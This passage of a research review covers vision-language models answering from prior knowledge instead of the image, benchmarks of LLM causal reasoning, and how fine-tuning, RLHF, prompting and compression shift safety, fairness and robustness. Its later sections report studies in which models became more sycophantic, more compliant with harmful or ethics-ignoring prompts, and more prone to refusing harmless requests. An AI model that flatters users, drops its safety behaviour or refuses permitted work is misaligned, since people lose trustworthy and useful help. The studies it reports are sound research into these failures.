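Alzahrani and colleagues usually turned reasoning off, so their main results are weak evidence of how models behave when they reason before answering. They are even weaker evidence for newer models that can also inspect the image with tools.

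### Where the usual answer wins

A model could give the usual answer because it missed the extra leg, or because it detected the leg but didn't use the information. Vo and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation by training a simple classifier on the output of vision-language models' image encoders. The classifier got the number of legs right 95.3% of the time. It may have picked up traces of the image editing, but its accuracy suggests that information about the legs usually reaches the rest of the model.

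Alzahrani and colleagues then looked at how the rest of the model uses the image. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the model must recognise the parrot from the picture. They also measured attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next processing step. In one Qwen model, the parts being counted received 35% more attention when the answer was right than when it was wrong.

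This is only a correlation, so they also changed the attention directly. They added $\log\alpha$ to the attention score $z$ of each image patch showing the counted parts. Attention weights are proportional to $e^{z}$, so this multiplies the patch's weight by $\alpha$ (2 or 3) before the model rescales all the weights to sum to 1. The table compares the result with three other changes.

| Change | Models | Change in accuracy | Change in usual-number answers |
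|---|---|---|---|
| Blur everything except the counted parts | 16 | +4.3 points | −4.8 points |
| Warn that some images are altered | 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
| Switch reasoning on | 4 | +3.8 | −3.2 |
| Increase attention to the counted parts | 14 | +3.3 | −4.0 |

Each change recovered about a tenth or less of the 42-point drop. The attention result is also a best case, because it uses the best of 12 settings for each model. Low attention to the legs is probably part of the cause, but either it isn't the main part or this method corrects it badly. Blurring is also limited because an unblurred leg or feather can still reveal the animal.

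Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *Pixels Versus Priors*, traced the competition between what an image shows and what a model already knows through the model's layers, the successive stages of its processing. They changed the colour or relative size of everyday objects in pictures, then asked three models, each with about 7 billion parameters, about the object shown and about such objects in general. For a picture of a blue strawberry, the correct answer to "What color is this strawberry?" is blue, but the answer to "What color are most strawberries?" is still red.

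Applying the model's final output step to the intermediate results at each layer shows which answer the model favoured there. When the question was about most strawberries, "red" typically gained probability in the middle and later layers before "blue" overtook it near the end. When the question was about this strawberry, "blue" was usually much more probable than "red" by the middle layers. The two answers switched order at least once in 58% of the colour cases for LLaVA-Next, but in only 11% for Janus-Pro.

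The researchers could also push a model towards either answer. For each of $D$ altered images, they recorded the internal state at the last word of the prompt, $h$, under both questions, and averaged the difference:

$$v=\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\left(h_i^{\text{this}}-h_i^{\text{most}}\right).$$

On questions that the model had originally got wrong, adding $v$ to the internal state in a few middle-to-late layers switched 92.5% of the colour answers and 74.6% of the size answers from prior knowledge to the image. Pushing in the opposite direction worked less well, switching 46% to 57% of the colour answers. This is strong evidence that those layers help to determine whether these three models answer from prior knowledge or from the image.

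Models usually relied on the image when asked about a strawberry's colour, but when asked to count legs they often gave the usual number instead of the number shown. This may be because a strawberry's colour is visible all over it, while counting requires a model to find and separate each leg. The two studies also tested different models, which may explain part of the difference.

### A parallel from text

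A language model can also get the right answer about a text without relying on the text. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), models reported how many errors they found in each of 123 items. Without a hint, GPT-5.4 reported 7.3 errors too many on average. With the true number in the prompt, it reported 0.15 too many. This improvement doesn't show that it detected errors better, because when the prompt gave a number that was two too high, its count was also exactly two too high every time.

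The GPT and Claude models repeated the inflated number in 93% to 100% of their answers. The two Gemini models never took this shortcut, but they were still inaccurate, reporting between two and three errors too few whatever the prompt said.

### When is it a mistake to rely on prior knowledge?

The five-legged dog doesn't quite fit the bear diagram. Snow doesn't make an animal a polar bear, but being a dog is the reason a dog normally has four legs. A model that answers "four" is therefore using a cause of the usual number, but it ignores the legs in the picture, which the question is about. A rule to "use only causal features" wouldn't prevent this mistake.

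Prior knowledge can also make a model more accurate. Suppose one dog photograph in 10,000 shows five legs, and a model that counts carefully still sees five legs on 5% of four-legged dogs. It will be wrong about 500 times in 10,000 photographs if it reports its count, and only once if it always answers "four". But always answering "four" would score zero on a test in which every dog has five legs.

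Whether a model should rely on the image or on what it learned in training depends on the question. The models Golovanevsky and colleagues tested answered over 80% of questions about "this" object correctly on the altered images. On the colour questions about "most" objects, their accuracy fell from 84–87% with a normal picture to 38–47% with an altered one, because they wrongly relied on the image. Training models simply to rely more on the image would probably make this error more common.

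There is good evidence that the models in the counting tests did not fail just because they took "How many legs does this animal have?" as a question about dogs in general. In CounterCount, warning models that some images were altered and telling them to count only what they saw raised average accuracy only from 49.5% to 53.8%. Vo and colleagues likewise found that telling models to rely only on the image helped very little. Even with clear instructions, the models often failed, at least without extended reasoning.

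How much this matters depends on how often exceptions occur and how serious it is to miss them. Someone sorting holiday photographs will rarely see a five-legged dog, but a factory inspector is looking for products with missing parts. In CounterCount, missing parts were also harder for the models than added ones. The models gave the usual number 64% to 67% of the time when the researchers had removed something, compared with 22% to 36% when they had added something.

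## Can the models reason about cause and effect?

A model that bases its decisions on the right features may still be unable to work out whether a treatment helps patients. Tests of this kind of causal reasoning pair a description of a situation with a question about an intervention or a counterfactual.

### Two treatments for kidney stones

A medical study compared two treatments for kidney stones. Treatment A included open surgery, and treatment B included less invasive procedures.

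| | Cured by A | Cured by B |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Treatment A did better on both small and large stones, yet treatment B did better overall. This reversal, an example of Simpson's paradox, arose because doctors tended to choose A for large stones, which are harder to treat. Three quarters of A's patients had large stones, compared with 23% of B's.

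To estimate what would happen if every patient received the same treatment, one keeps the cure rate for each size of stone but weights it by how common that size is among all 700 patients. With $X$ for the treatment, $Y=1$ for a cure and $Z$ for the size of the stone, the adjustment formula is

$$P(Y=1\mid do(X=x))=\sum_z P(Y=1\mid X=x,Z=z)\,P(Z=z).$$

Small stones make up 51% of the total, so A would cure $0.51\times0.93+0.49\times0.73\approx83\%$ of patients and B would cure $0.51\times0.87+0.49\times0.69\approx78\%$. A's cure rate is about five percentage points higher.

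The formula is correct here only if stone size is the one thing that affects both the choice of treatment and the chance of a cure. Suppose instead that the numbers in the table were the same, but doctors had chosen the treatment by tossing a coin, and the first two rows separated patients with little swelling the day after treatment from those with a lot. B would then be the better treatment instead of A, partly because it caused less swelling, and adjusting for swelling would wrongly remove that benefit.

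### Why observations alone can't settle it

A structural causal model describes a situation by listing the mechanism that produces each variable and the probabilities of any outside influences. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves that for almost every such model, there is another that produces exactly the same observations but gives different answers about interventions.

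Their causal hierarchy theorem extends this to counterfactuals, which even a perfect set of experiments almost never determines. There are exceptions, such as a model in which one variable copies another, but a causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being one.

Bareinboim and colleagues stress that, despite the theorem, observations can be enough to learn about causes when combined with assumptions about the mechanisms. The kidney stone answer came from the table plus the knowledge that doctors took stone size into account.

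### Are language models "causal parrots"?

*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) points out a "loop hole" that could let a language model gain causal knowledge from human-written text despite the theorem. A person can learn that altitude affects temperature by analysing measurements from many places or by reading it in an encyclopedia. The encyclopedia's sentence is an observation like any other piece of text, but it states a causal fact.

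Zečević and colleagues conjecture that this explains all of a language model's success with causal questions. On their account, a model answers correctly only when its training data contained the fact and repeating it reduced the training loss. The model would then be repeating causal knowledge without being able to infer causes. They acknowledge that proving this would require tracing the facts through the training data, which is hardly feasible.

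The main reply is that, besides isolated facts, web text contains reports of clinical trials, explanations of why machines fail, and statistics textbooks that give the adjustment formula. A trial report contains information from a real intervention, even though the model only reads about it. People also get much of their causal knowledge from other people's reports rather than from their own experiments.

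Zečević and colleagues would answer that reading a conclusion isn't the same as understanding it. The dispute is partly philosophical, but part of it is testable, because a model that can only repeat its training text should fail on problems whose answers nobody has written down.

Their own experiments offer a little evidence on this. They asked 20 questions about chains of causes, such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C. GPT-3 got 45% right and GPT-4 got all of them right, though an earlier version of the paper was online before GPT-4's training and may have been in its training data. Six questions in another set used invented words such as "Quab". GPT-3 got none of these right and GPT-4 got all six. Nobody had written about what Quabs cause, so GPT-4 must have applied a rule. It probably learned the rule from text, but most statisticians also learn such rules that way.

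### What a robust agent must have learned

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves the theorem mentioned earlier, that a sufficiently robust agent must have learned a causal model. The proof recovers this model from the agent's decisions.

Suppose a weather forecaster bets each day on whether there will be a storm, and a low barometer reading usually comes before one. Someone then pushes the needle down by hand and tells the forecaster. A forecaster that still bets on a storm is betting as if the reading caused storms, while one that ignores the needle is betting as if the reading were only a sign of them. A researcher could work out the whole causal diagram and its probabilities by trying many changes, alone and in random mixtures, and noting exactly where the best bet switches.

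The agent doesn't need to be perfect. Let $\sigma$ be a change to the environment, $\pi_\sigma$ the agent's way of choosing after that change, $\pi^*_\sigma$ the best possible way, and $U$ the payoff. The theorem requires that

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_\sigma}[U]\ \geq\ \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\sigma}[U]-\delta$$

for every $\sigma$ in the set. When $\delta$ is small, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to it, and the weakest causal links may be missing from the diagram.

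The set of changes covers every variable that affects the payoff, including ones the agent can't see, and all mixtures of changes to them. No pretrained model is known to be robust to anything close to this range of changes. Many lose accuracy when a researcher rewords an instruction or resizes a picture. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes would have learned part of the causal model, but they don't prove how much.

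The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment. This holds for a model that labels X-rays but not for an agent that changes airline bookings, although Richens and Everitt expect the proof can be extended. A follow-up, *General agents contain world models* (2025), shows that the conclusion fails for an agent that optimizes only for the immediate result, because it can act optimally without learning how its actions change the world.

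Even when the conditions hold, "learned" means only that the agent's choices contain the causal information. A model could make excellent predictions after every change and still be unable to answer a written question about kidney stones. The theorem also doesn't show that ordinary training will produce such an agent. If the training data are compatible with two causal models that require different decisions, no method of training on those data alone can guarantee the right decision.

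### Recalling a cause and calculating an effect

The early tests mostly asked for familiar facts. In 2023, Kıcıman and colleagues tested GPT models on the Tübingen pairs, a collection of 108 pairs of variables such as altitude and temperature. The task is to say which variable in each pair causes the other, so guessing would be right half the time. Richens and Everitt cite this work in crediting pretrained models with state-of-the-art accuracy on tests of causal reasoning, but note that researchers dispute how the models do it. Both sides of that dispute would expect a high score on familiar pairs, since the answers are in encyclopedias.

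Corr2Cause removes familiar facts by using abstract variables. The model is told which variables are correlated and must judge whether a causal claim follows. For example, if A and C are each correlated with B but not with each other, it follows under standard assumptions that B causes neither. If B caused both, A and C would normally be correlated.

CLadder, released by Jin and colleagues in 2023, has been more influential. *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) describes it as a set of about 10,000 yes-or-no questions, each generated by a program from a causal diagram of binary variables. A typical question gives a short story, the causal links between its variables and some probabilities, then asks, for example, whether a treatment raises the chance of recovery. The kidney stone problem would fit this format. Guessing would score about 50%.

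In the original study, GPT-3.5 scored 52.2% overall and GPT-4 scored 62.0%, according to *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026). Reasoning models did much better in *CRAwDAD* (2025), where DeepSeek-R1 scored 92.0% and OpenAI's o1 scored 89.0% on a sample of 100 questions.

In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) used the CLadder program to generate 9,866 new questions and tested a long series of GPT models on them.

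| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 55.5% | – |
| GPT-4 | 71.0% | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.6% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.3% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.4% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4% | 93.5% |

CLadder is therefore largely solved, at least by models that reason before answering. GPT-5.5 did about as well on the published questions as on the fresh ones, so it hadn't simply memorised the answers. It also scored 95.2% on published questions whose causal links contradict common sense, so everyday knowledge can't be the main reason for its success.

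### Is CLadder a test of reasoning?

Clarke and colleagues doubt that correct answers to the questions are evidence of causal reasoning. They trained a random forest, a simple statistical method that combines many decision trees, on surface features of the questions, including the length of the text, the first two probabilities and the presence of words such as "increase". The random forest can't represent a causal diagram, but it answered 86.8% of the questions correctly.

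Many questions have a shortcut. For those about whether a treatment raises the chance of recovery, comparing the first two probabilities is nearly always enough. The kidney stone problem is harder because that comparison gives the wrong answer. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner*, found similar shortcuts in the output of their own question generator. Before they filtered it, 57.9% of the questions about interventions and counterfactuals could be answered by a calculation from a lower level.

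CLadder has been public since 2023, so later models may have learned its patterns from copies on the web. Clarke and colleagues consider this the most likely explanation for the high scores, but their results for individual question types fit this explanation poorly.

| Type of question | Random forest | GPT-5.5 with reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collider bias | 100.0% | 94.5% | 69.7% |
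| Effect on those who were treated | 99.0% | 88.6% | 88.3% |
| Counterfactuals with fixed rules | 48.6% | 94.0% | 93.4% |

In the first row, the wording alone determines the answer. The answer to "Does X affect Y?" is always "no", and the answer to the negative version is always "yes". A model that had learned CLadder's patterns should find these questions the easiest, yet GPT-5.6 Sol missed 30% of them. In the last row, the surface features did not help the random forest, but both GPT models did very well. They may have used a subtler pattern, but not the ones Clarke and colleagues identified.

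Clarke and colleagues also removed the background and the causal diagram from the questions, which lowered the accuracy of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. These small drops are weaker evidence against reasoning than they seem, because a good reasoner can often guess the missing diagram. Most people who saw the kidney stone table, for example, would suspect that doctors had considered the size of the stone.

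Deleting probabilities makes the answer impossible to calculate, so Clarke and colleagues expected accuracy to fall to 50%, but it stayed 11 to 21 points higher. Sensible guessing could explain some of this. If a question asks which of two probabilities is higher, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, and hides one of them, a person who compares the visible one with 50% will be right 75% of the time. That can't explain why models still beat chance when every probability was deleted, so they must also have used the wording or background knowledge of the subject.

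In the most worrying result, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" in one question changed GPT-5.2's answers from always right to almost always wrong. On a nearly identical question with different variable names, it was right only 8% of the time. Reasoning seems to have been off in this test. With reasoning on, GPT-5.2 answered 99.1% of questions of this type correctly, so the instability may largely disappear when the model works through the calculation.

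A second benchmark, CounterBench, asks counterfactual questions about abstract variables. Every GPT model tested scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, where chance is 50%. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) also describes performance on the benchmark as nearly random. Clarke and colleagues take this as a sign that success on CLadder doesn't carry over to similar problems.

However, GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning did no better than GPT-3.5 on CounterBench, which would be surprising if the questions were clear. Dai and colleagues class the questions as ambiguous, and Clarke and colleagues asked for one-word answers, which leave no room to state an interpretation. The random forest scored 79.1% on CounterBench, and small open models rose from about 50% to between 59% and 72% after fine-tuning on 4,000 CLadder questions. If the GPT models had picked up the same patterns from the web, their scores should have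 risen too. CounterBench is unsolved, but it may measure how a model interprets the questions as much as how well it reasons.

### Problems that may have no answer

CLadder's questions are meant to contain everything needed to answer them. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) therefore describes such tests as measuring execution, meaning whether a model can do the calculation once it has the diagram and the numbers. A doctor or economist usually has to decide first which variables matter and whether the data can answer the question.

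UniCo, a test by Dai and colleagues, includes some of these decisions. It has 18 types of question, written in symbols, computer code or ordinary prose. Most ask for a number, so guessing hardly helps. GPT-5.4 mini averaged 46.1%, and its scores fell across Pearl's three levels, from 53% on association to 46% on interventions and 39% on counterfactuals. Much of the difficulty may be arithmetic, because the model got only 62% of the simplest probability questions right, and those involve no causes. It scored 36% on 100 questions about whether the effect of an intervention could be worked out at all. GPT-5.4 mini is a small model, so these scores are weak evidence about the strongest ones.

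*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) provides better evidence on causal reasoning. Its program invents a causal model, generates data from it, and has a language model write a story to match. An agent receives the story and data, but not the causal model, and can write and run code. Because the program can produce new problems at any time, an agent can't have seen the answers. The results stayed stable when the story and variable names changed but the underlying problem didn't.

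In one story, farmers receive a subsidy for irrigation. Irrigation increases soil erosion, but the permeability of the subsoil, which nobody has measured, affects both erosion and the decision to irrigate. Without those measurements, an economist can't use the adjustment formula, but might use the subsidy as an instrument, since it changes irrigation without otherwise affecting erosion. An instrument gives the average effect only with a further assumption, for example that irrigation has the same effect on every field. If the story doesn't justify such an assumption, the right response is to decline to answer.

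Leban and colleagues gave 12 agents a "realistic" exam of 100 tasks and a harder one of 200, three times each. The table shows the pass rates on the tasks with right-or-wrong answers, including the decision to abstain.

| Model | Realistic exam | Hard exam | Hard tasks passed in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.1% | 90.4% | 86.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% | 85.4% | 81.4% |
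| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 73.5% | 83.9% | 81.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 69.0% | 63.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.7% | 64.5% | 57.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 59.2% | 47.4% | 32.0% |

Claude Fable 5.1 did worse on the easier exam because its provider's safety filters blocked some tasks. The researchers screened out such tasks before the hard exam. The realistic exam also had only about 34 right-or-wrong tasks, so one task changes a run's score by about three points.

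Every agent worked out the causal diagram from a story almost perfectly on both exams, so that task is now solved. Deciding whether the data can answer the question remains unsolved for every agent except perhaps GPT-6 Astra. The most common reasoning error was to claim that an effect could be determined when it couldn't, usually because the story contained an instrumental variable. Some models answered nearly every answerable question correctly but abstained on only about half of the unanswerable ones.

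No agent was good at judging how precise its estimates were. A 95% interval should contain the true effect 95% of the time, but the agents' intervals did so less often. In three quarters of the misses, the estimate was about right but the interval was too narrow. Because of this weakness, GPT-6 Astra ranked fourth overall on the hard exam despite having the highest pass rate. A hospital that acted on such an estimate would have a good guess at a treatment's effect but too much confidence in it.

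### Which event was the cause?

All these tests concern the effects of a cause. Courts and accident investigators more often ask which of several events caused a particular outcome. Suppose event C leads to outcome E, but a backup, A, would have led to E if C hadn't happened. Most people would call C the cause. A rule that counts C as a cause only if E wouldn't have happened without it therefore gives the wrong answer.

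*Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested three early reasoning models on 25 puzzles of this kind. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking gave 14 fully correct answers, 9 partly correct and 2 wrong. OpenAI's o3-mini gave 2 fully correct, 11 partly correct and 12 wrong. The models were told not to write out their reasoning, which may have lowered their scores. The answer key also follows one definition of a cause, and philosophers have never agreed on one, so some answers marked wrong may reflect a different definition.

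### Causal questions about images and video

A photograph shows one moment, so a model has to supply most of the causal knowledge. *CCRV-Bench* (2026) tests whether vision-language models can do this while using what is in the picture. Each photograph comes with a diagram of which visible objects act on which others. The four tasks are to find these relations, predict what happens next, diagnose a cause, and say what would change if one relation stopped working.

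For a picture of a lamp hanging from a rope, for example, the last task might ask what would happen if the rope no longer held the lamp. A model could answer "it would fall" from the question alone. This danger is acknowledged in the benchmark's design for predictions, where a model may use clues that have little to do with the cause. Asking every question again without the picture, as Saxena and colleagues did in their robustness tests, would show how much a model relies on such clues.

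*Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (2026) introduces a test for image generators made up of 1,092 groups of three prompts, covering physics, biology, chemistry, geography and sociology. The first prompt in each group describes the world as it is. The second changes a law of nature and states what the result looks like. The third makes the same change without stating the result, which the generator has to infer.

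Suppose gravity pushed things upwards. The second prompt might ask for an apple resting on the ceiling, and the third for an apple that someone has just let go of. A generator that succeeds with the second and fails with the third can draw the scene but can't infer it. If it fails with both, it may be unable to draw such an unusual scene. When a commercial product uses a language model to rewrite prompts, success with the third is harder to interpret, because the language model may have done the reasoning.

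Video also shows the order of events, but it still only records what happened. A hundred films of a cock crowing before sunrise wouldn't show whether the sun would rise if someone kept the cock quiet. To answer that, a model needs knowledge about the sun that isn't in the films.

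## Do greater capability and further training repair these failures?

Larger models and longer reasoning have reduced many robustness failures and largely solved some tests of causal reasoning, but fairness has improved much less steadily. Further training often improves the property a developer is targeting but worsens another, and developers who check only accuracy can miss the damage.

### Applying older remedies to pretrained models

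Retraining a large model from scratch to make it fairer or more robust is usually too expensive. Liu and colleagues argue that developers may not need to, because fine-tuning, added parameters and trained prompts all minimise the same kind of average loss as ordinary training. Remedies that change this loss should therefore work in the cheaper stages too. Liu and colleagues identify three: penalising the model for using a feature, training it on altered examples, and giving some examples more weight. One formula can contain all three:

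$$\underset{\theta}{\arg\min}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\Big[\max_{x'\in T(x_i)}\ell\big(f(x';\Theta,\theta),\,y_i\big)-\lambda\,\ell\big(h(f_k(x_i;\Theta,\theta);\phi),\,d_i\big)\Big]$$

$\Theta$ stands for the frozen pretrained parameters and $\theta$ for the few that the developer trains. The set $T(x_i)$ contains the example and its permitted alterations, and the maximum selects the version on which the model does worst. The term after the minus sign is the penalty from the earlier discussion of causality, with strength $\lambda$, for revealing an unwanted feature $d_i$ to the side network $h$, whose parameters are $\phi$. Each example has weight $\alpha_i$. With no alterations, no penalty and equal weights, the formula describes ordinary fine-tuning.

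In the turtle example, a developer could give each of the 100 photographs with an unusual background 19 times the normal weight. Unusual backgrounds would then count as much as usual ones, so the background rule would be right only half the time and shape would be the better clue. But someone would first have to label the backgrounds, and the model might memorise the 100 photographs because they count so heavily.

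The mathematical claim holds for the methods it covers, and researchers have applied all three remedies to pretrained models. Some changed the demographic words in a sentence and trained the model to keep the same predictions. Robust training against altered images works on CLIP, though it can lower accuracy on unaltered images. But a shared formula doesn't guarantee that a remedy will work equally well everywhere. The average covers only the new training examples, so it doesn't protect abilities that those examples don't use.

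Human-feedback training fits the formula less well, because the model learns from scores for its own answers rather than from a fixed set of correct ones. Liu and colleagues treat it separately. They suspect it suits qualities that are hard to define mathematically, such as politeness, while the older remedies suit robustness and fairness.

### Fine-tuning can undo some of the benefits of pretraining

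CLIP models trained on the web kept only part of their robustness after fine-tuning on ImageNet. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) attributes such losses to the new final layer, which makes large errors at first. Training corrects these errors partly by changing features that already worked. The changed features fit the fine-tuning data but may no longer suit other kinds of input. Training the final layer alone first, then the whole network, reduces this problem. Another remedy from the same period is to average the parameters of the original and fine-tuned models.

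In *Decomposed Trust*, Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025) found a much larger side effect in language models. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on mathematics, then described immoral actions to it and added instructions to ignore ethical rules. The 7-billion-parameter base model judged 10.2% of the actions "not wrong" before this training and 91.8% afterwards. The measure counts only immoral actions, so a model that called everything wrong would get a perfect score. Part of the change may therefore be a new default answer rather than a loss of moral judgement.

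The effect of further training also depends on the model. In *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, Paramkusham (2026) fine-tuned three models with 1 to 2.6 billion parameters on medical, legal or financial text, in 216 runs. On TruthfulQA, where the maximum score is 1, Gemma 2's score fell by 0.056 to 0.069 after medical or financial training, while Llama 3.2's rose by about 0.02 after legal or financial training. The refusal rate for harmful requests also fell in the models with earlier safety training, by 3.3 percentage points on average and by 10.3 points for Gemma after medical training.

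Paramkusham tried three ways to preserve safety, and none made these models less likely to comply with harmful requests. Training on ranked pairs of answers had little effect. Adding a separately trained set of safety parameters also changed compliance little, but it lowered Gemma's TruthfulQA score by another 0.04. Mixing safety examples into the training data raised compliance by 9.6 points on average.

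The last result doesn't isolate the effect of adding safety examples, because the runs that included them also used more than four times as many legal and financial examples as the ordinary runs. Safety examples made up only about 7% of those mixtures. The extra training on legal and financial text may have caused some of the harm.

A scoring mistake also made Llama 3.2 look several times more compliant with harmful requests than it was. Paramkusham's program searched for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry, but" and at first missed those with a curly apostrophe.

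### Human feedback can make a model more agreeable

Reinforcement learning from human feedback maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right],$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The model's probabilities are $\pi_\theta$ now and were $\pi_0$ before this stage, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for changing too much. Fairness enters this formula only if it influenced the annotators' rankings.

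In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) tested four models with up to 7 billion parameters before and after training on about 100,000 ranked pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset. The models first learned to imitate the preferred answers, then went through either reinforcement learning or a simpler method that trains them directly on the pairs.

The share of immoral actions that the models failed to recognise fell from 56.8% to 38.3% with reinforcement learning and to 40.3% with the simpler method. But their rate of agreement with stereotyped statements rose from under 40% to over 80%, mostly during the imitation stage. Their accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by an average of 25%, and they leaked more private information, while toxicity barely changed.

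Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju suggest that the models learned to agree with users. The tests make such agreement hard to distinguish from prejudice. Every statement in the bias test is a stereotype, so agreeing with it counts as bias. In the ethics test, the question is whether an action goes against human morality, and every action is immoral, so "yes" is always correct. A model that said "yes" more often would therefore look both more ethical and more prejudiced. A tendency to agree can't explain the drop on TruthfulQA, which was multiple choice.

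The training data may also have contributed, since software rated 5.7% of the preferred answers as toxic. Some developers add their own safety data, so these results are weak evidence about current chatbots. Hofmann and colleagues' dialect tests suggest the commercial training of the time reduced open stereotypes but left hidden ones in place.

### Changing behaviour without training

Developers can also add instructions to a prompt, edit a model's internal activations, or change how it chooses the next token. Si and colleagues tested eight such methods on four models. The table shows three of them on Mistral 7B. "Goal" adds an instruction to put safety first, with two worked examples. SEA-B edits the activations to reduce bias, and DoLa compares the predictions of different layers to make answers more truthful.

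| Method | Successful attacks | Accuracy on BBQ | Accuracy on general knowledge | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 86.7% | 55.6% | 9% |
| Goal | 1.0% | 47.0% | 32.8% | 38% |
| SEA-B | 84.0% | 89.3% | 56.5% | 4% |
| DoLa | 77.0% | 86.7% | 55.6% | 5% |

Goal stopped nearly all the attacks, but accuracy on the BBQ bias test fell by almost 40 points. Accuracy on general knowledge fell too, so the BBQ result doesn't show that the model relied more on stereotypes. Another language model rated the model's open-ended answers higher than before, so the added instructions may have interfered only with answering multiple-choice questions.

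SEA-B slightly improved accuracy on BBQ but made the model easier to attack and its open-ended answers much worse. Si and colleagues also tried eight combinations of methods on a Llama 2 model, but none improved safety, truthfulness and bias together.

More capable models lost less accuracy under mild instructions. A standard safety prompt lowered BBQ accuracy by 9.9 points for Mistral 7B but by only 2.4 for Llama 3.1 70B. Goal still lowered the larger model's accuracy by 29.3 points.

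### Compression affects some dimensions more than others

Developers often shrink a trained model to make it cheaper to run. Quantisation does this by storing each parameter less precisely. In *Enhancing Trustworthiness with Mixed Precision*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied two quantisation methods, AWQ and GPTQ, to a Llama 2 chat model with 13 billion parameters. Storing each parameter in 8 bits changed little. At 4 bits, accuracy on general knowledge questions barely changed with either method. But on text altered to mislead the model, GPTQ lowered accuracy by more than 10%, while AWQ raised it.

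The fairness score with GPTQ fell at 4 bits but was high again at 3 bits. This uneven pattern suggests that one measurement at one setting is weak evidence of how compression affects fairness in general. Lu and colleagues found that a vote among versions of the model with different precision raised scores by up to 5.8%, though running several versions offsets some of the savings from compression.

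Low-rank factorisation replaces a large table of parameters with the product of two thinner ones. For example, replacing a 5,000 by 5,000 table with two 5,000 by 1,000 tables reduces the number of parameters from 25 million to 10 million. Asante and colleagues used three versions of this method to halve the size of a Llama 2 base model with 13 billion parameters. The compressed models revealed less of their training data, but they were more likely to repeat private details from a conversation and worse at judging whether actions were wrong.

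### When dimensions conflict

Asante and colleagues also found that improving robustness can widen the gap between groups. With singular value decomposition, the basic version of low-rank factorisation, the model lost less accuracy on misleading text. But the method also increased the differences between groups in predictions of who earns more than $50,000 a year, as measured by demographic parity and equalized odds. A newer version, BASEL, improved robustness with almost no change in these differences, so greater robustness doesn't have to widen the gap.

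The gain in robustness may be smaller than it looks. Asante and colleagues measured robustness by subtracting accuracy on misleading text from accuracy on the original text, and a compressed model that makes more mistakes on the original text has less accuracy to lose.

Some conflicts arise because two tests reward opposite habits. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) compared 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. Models that did well on two tests of refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on a test of answering harmless ones, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. Making a model refuse more will usually raise its score on the first kind of test and lower it on the second, unless the model also gets better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

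A penalty can create a conflict too if it removes legitimate information, as the fairness penalty on age did in the synthetic hospital data.

Other apparent conflicts disappear when more models are tested. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models recognised harmless actions by agents and how well they avoided carrying out harmful tasks. The correlation between the two was −0.64 among the first seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but 0.02 among 18 models. A quarter of random groups of seven drawn from those 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

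### Is greater scale enough?

If every dimension improved with capability, developers could fix these failures by building better general models. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety benchmark scores rise with capability. They scored the capability of 26 chat models using the weighted combination of 12 general benchmarks that best captured the differences between models. They then calculated the rank correlation between this capability score and the models' scores on each safety benchmark.

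| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral rules | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, clear questions | Finds the answer in the text | 0.77 |
| Discrim-Eval | Decides similarly for different groups | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Doesn't favour stereotyped sentences | 0.29 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Doesn't guess from stereotypes | −0.37 |
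| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" to present a gain in capability as progress on safety. But a strong correlation between capability and test scores is also good news, since it suggests that more capable models will probably avoid more misconceptions without special effort. A weak correlation may show that capability doesn't help, but a test with random scores would also have a correlation near zero.

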